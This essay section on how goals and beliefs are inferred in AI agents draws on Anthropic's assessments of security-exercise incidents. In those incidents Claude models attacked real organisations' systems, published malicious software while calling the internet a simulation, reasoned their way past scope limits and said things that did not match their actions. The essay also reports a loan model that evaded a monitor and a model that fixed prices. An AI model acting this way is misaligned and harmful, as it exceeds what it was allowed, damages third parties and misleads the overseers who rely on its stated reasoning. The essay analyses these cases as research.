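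But a mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69. In the hologram room, if Alexander's robot can shoot either the projector or the hologram, it always shoots the hologram, which leaves the blue in place. It would therefore get the highest possible score for the goal of reducing blue, although it never reduces any. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such cases a negative score, but the robot would then appear to have the goal of preserving the blue. It would be better to score the robot across a wider range of situations.

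The choice of variables causes similar trouble. If goals can be about the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to act that way. If the variables leave out what the system actually cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of the *evidence* for a goal, and accept that a system with a low score may still have one. They also show that if a system's choices affect an outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. So a high score can't show whether the system pursues something as an end or only as a means.

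Nor does an observer always have a goal in mind to test. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a way of behaving looks like the product of pursuing *some* goal. Every way of behaving is the best one for some reward function, but some are nearly the best for many more reward functions than others. Their measure is a ratio:

P(behaviour, if someone picked a reward at random and optimised for it) ÷ P(behaviour, if someone picked the behaviour at random)

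Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small artificial environments, solved half of them for random rewards, and trained a program to tell the solutions from random behaviour. The most useful clue was whether the system stayed where it was. Systems whose behaviour scored as more goal-directed tended to stay put less and keep more states within reach.

### Betting on a lift

All these methods try to infer a goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from known goals and proves that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment.

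The proof works by offering the agent choices that resemble bets. Suppose that the hospital robot with the parcel for room 12 calls a lift that comes 70% of the time, and that we don't know this figure. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press the green button, and then have the lift come at most *k* times in the next ten calls;
- press the red button, and then have it come more than *k* times.

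The robot can't influence the lift, so it can only pick the more likely outcome. When *k* is 6, the lift has a 35% chance of coming at most six times, and a competent robot presses red. When *k* is 7, the chance is 62%, and it presses green. We can work out from this switch alone that the lift comes between about 65% and 74% of the time, even though the robot never gave us a probability. More calls would narrow the range.

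In general, let P be the probability that an action in one state leads to a certain other state. Suppose that the agent achieves every goal of up to *n* steps at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. Its choices then determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,001 steps. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change.

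Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did not meet the theorem's main assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from the agents' choices, and the model improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent can be perfect at every such goal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. This fits Alexander's robot, which needs no idea of what happens after it fires.

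The original proof covered only agents that never choose at random and can always observe the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions and requires competence at far fewer goals. For the new proof to apply to an agent that randomises, the agent has to do more than half as well as the best possible agent. Otherwise it could toss a coin between the green and red buttons. It would win half of its bets, which is at least half as many as any agent could win, and its choices would reveal nothing about the lift.

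This is much better evidence of something like belief than success at a single task. It does not prove that the agent *uses* the information to plan, and Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows. The agent's choices contain the information, but they might come from a vast table that nobody designed as a model of anything. The theorem also recovers how the lift really behaves, which the agent must have got roughly right. If we assume instead that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. A robot that wrongly thought the lift came half the time would switch buttons at a lower *k*.

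The theorem is less useful for understanding desire, because the observer supplies the goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer instead knows the environment and the agent's behaviour, and tries to work out what the agent wants. An observer who knew neither the agent's beliefs nor its desires would have to infer both at once.

### When values get into the beliefs

All of this assumes that there are separate beliefs and desires to infer. *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), an essay from the AI company Conjecture, argues that in people the two usually aren't separate. In its main example, which is political, people often deny evidence that threatens their values or examine it much more critically than other evidence. The usual view treats this as noise in a system where one part stores beliefs, another stores values, and a third combines them into decisions. But people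 have many biases, and the model needs another correction for each. Conjecture suspects that the model itself is wrong, and that beliefs, values and ways of deciding are entangled from the start.

If so, a model that maps beliefs and desires to actions can't treat them as independent inputs. In the umbrella example, we could change the chance of rain without changing the walker's utilities, but we couldn't do that if her estimate of the rain depended on how much she wanted to go out.

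The belief-desire model can accommodate some entanglement, since it already allows a change of belief to change a desire, as with Hume's fruit. Conjecture's political example is harder to accommodate because values influence beliefs in it, but it doesn't show that values and beliefs are inseparable. To recognise that someone's politics has distorted his view of the evidence, we must be able to distinguish, at least roughly, what he values from what he believes.

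Conjecture accepts that the separation "works to some degree", and that people can create it locally with some effort. In the essay's example, someone proposes building a tool, and a colleague tells him there may be better ways to do the job. He resists at first, partly because the idea is his own. If he separates how he feels about the idea from what he expects the tool to do, he can use his colleague's evidence. An observer trying to predict whether he will build the tool should ask about both his feelings and his expectations, and ask again after the conversation.

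## Language-model agents whose actions depart from their stated goals

An observer of Alexander's robot has only its movements and its program to go on. An agent built on a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, also leaves a written record. Someone gives it a goal in words and a list of commands it can use. The model writes some reasoning, called its "chain of thought", and then a command. An ordinary program runs the command, adds the result to the text and returns it all to the model for another round. This can continue for thousands of rounds.

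An observer can therefore compare the goal the agent was given, the reasoning it wrote and what it did. Researchers can also stop the record at any point, change a line and run the same model again from there as often as they like. They call this *resampling*, and nobody can do it with a person.

### An exercise on the real internet

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used resampling in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) to examine four incidents that occurred while a Claude model was doing a security exercise. The model had to find a hidden piece of data, the "flag", in a fictional scenario. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left the connection open, and the model broke into real organisations' systems.

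In the run that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository and got into a security company's database, while repeatedly describing the internet as a simulation in its reasoning. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it regretted making such a strong claim "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

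At least three explanations are possible. Mythos 5 may have falsely believed that none of the systems it accessed were real. It may have recognized that they might be real but given that possibility too little weight. Or the goal of finding the flag may have been so strong that it also affected how the model interpreted the evidence.

To see whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run by itself. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled a result as real in its reasoning after only 1% of its actions. It treated the result as part of the simulation after 72% and did not address the question after the other 27%. Part of this gap may exist because the original model had been told that it had no internet access, while the fresh copies had not. But so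 many contrary results should have outweighed one sentence in the instructions.

Anthropic then resampled the run from just before the model committed to publishing the software. When it added signs of a real system, the model wrote that its target might be real about 88% of the time, up from 11%, but still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, much as before. In one run the model wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless". Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the software by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of runs.

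One way to read this pattern is through expected utility theory. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to finding the flag and −H to harming a real company. If p is the probability that the company is real, the agent should continue as long as p × H is less than 1. An agent with an H of 20 should stop once p reaches 5%, while one that stops only at 95% must have an H of about 1.05, barely more than the value of the flag. On this reading, Mythos 5 considered the possibility of harm but gave the harm very little weight, which Anthropic calls recklessness.

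Another result suggests that the model's own recent activity also affected its behavior. Anthropic inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the model read this immediately before acting, it stopped 90% of the time. With one turn of its own activity in between, it stopped 55% of the time, and with three turns, 40%. An agent with fixed beliefs and utilities should stop equally often in all three cases.

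The model's stated beliefs also changed in a direction that supported its goal. At one point it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but it lowered this to 1 or 2% when a questioner asked why it was going ahead. In 56% of cases where Mythos 5 had admitted some chance of real harm and then had to justify continuing, it went back to insisting that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. An interim post, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), called the problem "motivated reasoning". Conjecture described this kind of entanglement in people, where a goal influences the beliefs that are supposed to guide its pursuit.

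### The wrong company

A false belief about permission better explains another of the incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. In its reasoning, the model called the company's website real, but it attacked the site anyway. When Anthropic paused the run and questioned the model, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system.

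Resampling showed which of these two beliefs mattered.

| What Anthropic added to the record | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record for a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

This resembles the tests that Heyes and Dickinson demanded for animals. Further proof that the company existed made no difference, because the model had already accepted that. Evidence about permission changed its behaviour, as expected if it was acting on a belief that it had permission. After the notice, most of the model's remaining activity was reading without changing anything.

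But the false belief is a weak excuse. Only 1.5% of the reruns contained output questioning whether the model had permission. When the model was asked who had authorised it to attack a real company's system, its answer every time was that nobody had.

In both incidents, the model seems to have acted on the goal it was given. Anthropic found no sign that the models had any other goal or tried to hide what they were doing. But they pursued their assigned goals past limits that people had taken for granted. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise.

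Mythos 5's conduct extended beyond one faulty set-up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both later models. The later models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test can't show how they would behave if they wrote the same thing and were wrong.

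### Does the written reasoning drive the action?

A model's reasoning would be a poor guide to why it acted if the reasoning had no influence on its actions. Researchers can test for that influence by writing part of the reasoning themselves. In a third incident, an internal research model at Anthropic attacked outside systems, noticed the name of a real company and stopped. Anthropic reran the model many times from that moment, sometimes supplying the start of its reasoning, and counted how often it backed off within ten steps.

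| How the reasoning began | Runs in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| In the model's own words | 5.5% |
| With a neutral statement | 14% |
| With a statement that the surroundings were real | 100% |
| With a statement that the surroundings were simulated | 0% |

So the written reasoning can determine what the model does. This seems to conflict with the results for Mythos 5, which wrote that its target *might* be real and carried on. But Mythos 5 also backed away from its original plan when it had an unambiguous statement to act on. Perhaps both models act on unambiguous statements and disregard hedged ones, but this is only a guess because they are different models in different situations.

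The reasoning can also leave things out. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Mythos 5's reasoning referred to its surroundings as simulated for 234 of its actions, and in 44 of these cases the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool's descriptions sometimes contain fabrications.

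Trusting a model's stated reasoning can mislead. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems used another Claude model to look for reckless behaviour. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions, their results and the messages to the model. Anscombe thought that a man could not settle what he intended just by announcing it, and the same seems true of Mythos 5.

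A model's answers about what it would do can also be a poor guide to what it does. Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It answered no 225 times out of 300, but in 210 of those cases it continued its task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plan. The answer and the action can be consistent, because someone can sincerely say that she would stop if the danger were real while thinking that it isn't. But such an answer gives little reassurance if the model nearly always finds a way to continue. In a business simulation, another model, Claude Fable 5, found reasons to fix prices after describing price-fixing as unethical.

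### Measuring each block once

The security incidents were long and messy, so it is hard to say how well the models could have done. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler setting to test whether models fully use their abilities to pursue a given goal. One task was to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure the blocks as often as it liked. Each measurement was off by a random amount, typically about 10% of the block's height, so several measurements of the same block gave a better estimate than one.

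The researchers first gave each model the separate job of estimating a block's height. From its errors there, they simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it measured just as carefully during the larger task. They then calculated

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score its abilities allow − random score)

Suppose two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the model measures well enough to build one of 18 cm. If it builds towers of 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm of a possible 3 cm over chance, so it scores 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as that ability allows. Under MacDermott and colleagues' measure, by contrast, a clumsy mouse gets a low score however hard it tries.

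In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Most scored below the maximum, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, but then built its towers without taking any more.

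Lack of ability doesn't explain the models' less careful measuring, since they measured more carefully when they had nothing else to do. The length of the text doesn't explain it either. Encouragement helped a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even when encouraged it built worse towers than it was able to.

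The models might have had a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage a fifth measurement of the same block. If so, a low score shows only that a model had other goals besides the one in its instructions, not that it lacks goals. The scores may also be too high. If a model was already careless in the separate measuring job, the researchers would have underestimated its ability and overestimated how much of that ability it used.

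### Ten buttons

Gemini's remark about taking more measurements was one line in a transcript, but in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model works out the right action and then takes another. They mainly tested Gemma 2 27B, a medium-sized model from Google. The model chose among buttons that gave random rewards, some higher on average than others, and had 50 presses to collect as much as it could.

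A good strategy is to score each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and press the one with the highest score. The bonus is larger for buttons one has tried less often. Suppose the red button has averaged a reward of 0.5 over ten presses and has a bonus of 0.3, while the blue one gave 0.2 on its only press and has a bonus of 1. Blue has the higher score, 1.2 against 0.8, because it might turn out to be much better than it looks.

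The researchers told Gemma to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet even with a correct calculation in front of it, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 64%.)

This looks like akrasia, but it is akrasia only if the calculation was the model's judgement of what to do. Gemma may have produced the calculation because the instructions asked for one, while something else selected the button, much as Aristotle's drunk could recite Empedocles without using what he knew.

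The reasoning still helped, however. In a version of the game with ten buttons and simpler instructions, the model tried about 65% of the buttons when it reasoned in writing and only 25% when it did not. Schmied and colleagues also narrowed the gap between reasoning and action by training smaller versions of Gemma on the rewards their choices earned. The smallest version still left many buttons untried unless its training included an extra reward for pressing new ones.

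The results are for small and medium-sized models from 2024, and current models may no longer fail at this game. But Mythos 5, which is far more capable than Gemma, also wrote down a consideration that should have changed its action and then proceeded as before.

### Some beliefs, but which ones?

Philosophers disagree about whether any language model has beliefs, though it is convenient to say that Mythos 5 believed or did not believe "this is a simulation." Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some agents built on language models have both beliefs and desires.

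The main example is a group of simulated characters in Smallville, a virtual town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character consists of a language model and a file of sentences about its background, its goals and what it has observed. The program selects the sentences most relevant at the moment, and the model uses them to draw general conclusions and plan the day. One character started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there and changed its plans to suit them.

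Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test this character against several theories. On one common view, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The character seems to meet both conditions. It also passes Dennett's test, because little besides the party connects all its conversations. The best candidate for one of its beliefs is a sentence in its file, because the program uses such sentences to guide what the character does.

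Some theories also require consciousness. On one of them, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be happening, so a system that can't feel anything can't desire anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act purely out of duty, without pleasure, and still desire to do what is right. They add that we could plausibly know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires before we knew whether the aliens were conscious.

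The argument works well for the party, where the character's actions fit the contents of the character's file. Mythos 5 is a harder case. Its record contained many sentences describing the internet as a simulation, but it did not quite behave like an agent that believed them. It hedged when it saw signs of a real system, continued anyway, and changed course only when the evidence was unmistakable.

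Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why such cases are hard to settle. Testing a detector for deliberate deception requires clear examples of it, and identifying them requires knowing what a model believes and is trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues argue that this is difficult at best, and that there may be no definite answer for current models.

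One example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is obviously sceptical, it is probably not thinking about what the owner believes.

Similar doubts arise with a model that other researchers had trained to assess loan applications. A monitor would have penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe applicants of certain nationalities more critically without mentioning it. The model might have been planning to fool the monitor, or it might have acquired a reflex for describing some applicants harshly. Smith and colleagues think the narrow training makes a reflex more likely, but they would want further tests.

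Language models readily play roles, so a model that deceives someone in an invented scenario may be following an instruction to act as a deceiver. A prompt can also seem to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts an earlier one may not be a lie. These problems are greatest in simple conversations, where a model's only actions are the things it writes, so its words can't be compared with separate conduct. Agents that can run commands provide more evidence, but their actions may still fit several goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as systems improve, because an agent with the wrong goals may find it useful to behave well.

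Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could accept all this. A system may have beliefs and desires even if we can't tell which ones, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can know that someone has preferences without being able to work them out from her behaviour. Anthropic ran the kind of test that Smith and colleagues recommend, changing the evidence in front of a model and checking whether its actions changed. This gave a fairly clear answer for Opus 4.7, but it may be a mistake to expect one for Mythos 5, since what it wrote and what it did need not have come from a single state.

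### A language model inside a BDI loop

The characters in Smallville already resemble BDI agents, because their program stores observations, goals and plans as text and feeds them to the model in a fixed order. Agiollo and Omicini's survey also includes BDI systems that use language models for some of the steps. Their designers hope the model will add the flexibility older BDI programs lacked, while the BDI loop keeps the model to its goals and limits.

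The Valentine's Day party shows that such an arrangement can sustain a plan over many conversations, but it does not show that the same model would have failed without the arrangement. Evidence that structure helps has to come from experiments that changed one part of an agent's surroundings at a time.

Schmied and colleagues made their agents press every button once before choosing freely. This rule helped more than any other method they compared, and with it Gemma 2 27B did almost as well as the standard strategy. The model could evidently use information about the buttons once an external rule made it collect that information.

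A BDI program checks each option against the agent's existing commitments on every loop. Anthropic's reminder about scope did something similar, but only once, and it worked far better when it was the last thing Mythos 5 read. This suggests repeating the limits before every action, although 10% of runs continued even when the reminder came last. A filter outside the model that refused to execute forbidden commands would not depend on the model following the limits.

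Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent drops a goal once it no longer believes the goal is possible. The internal research model had no such option when its target shut down partway through the exercise, so it went looking for the target and ended up attacking other people's systems. Anthropic reran this part and told the model it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns of finding that the target was gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outside system.

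Developers can also train this rule into the model. Anthropic made some training tasks impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It then tested a version of Mythos 5 trained on a wider range of such tasks for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. That version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

None of these experiments compares a complete BDI loop with the same model running freely. If the model also writes the loop's list of beliefs, the loop can rely on false ones. Mythos 5's run was so long that its record had to be summarized twice. Early in the run, the model acknowledged in up to about 88% of its answers to Anthropic's questions that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to between 5 and 25% well before the first summary and was close to zero after it, until the second summary brought it back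 up to about 40%. If a BDI loop had stored "the internet here is simulated" after the first summary, it would have filtered every later option correctly, but on the basis of a false belief.
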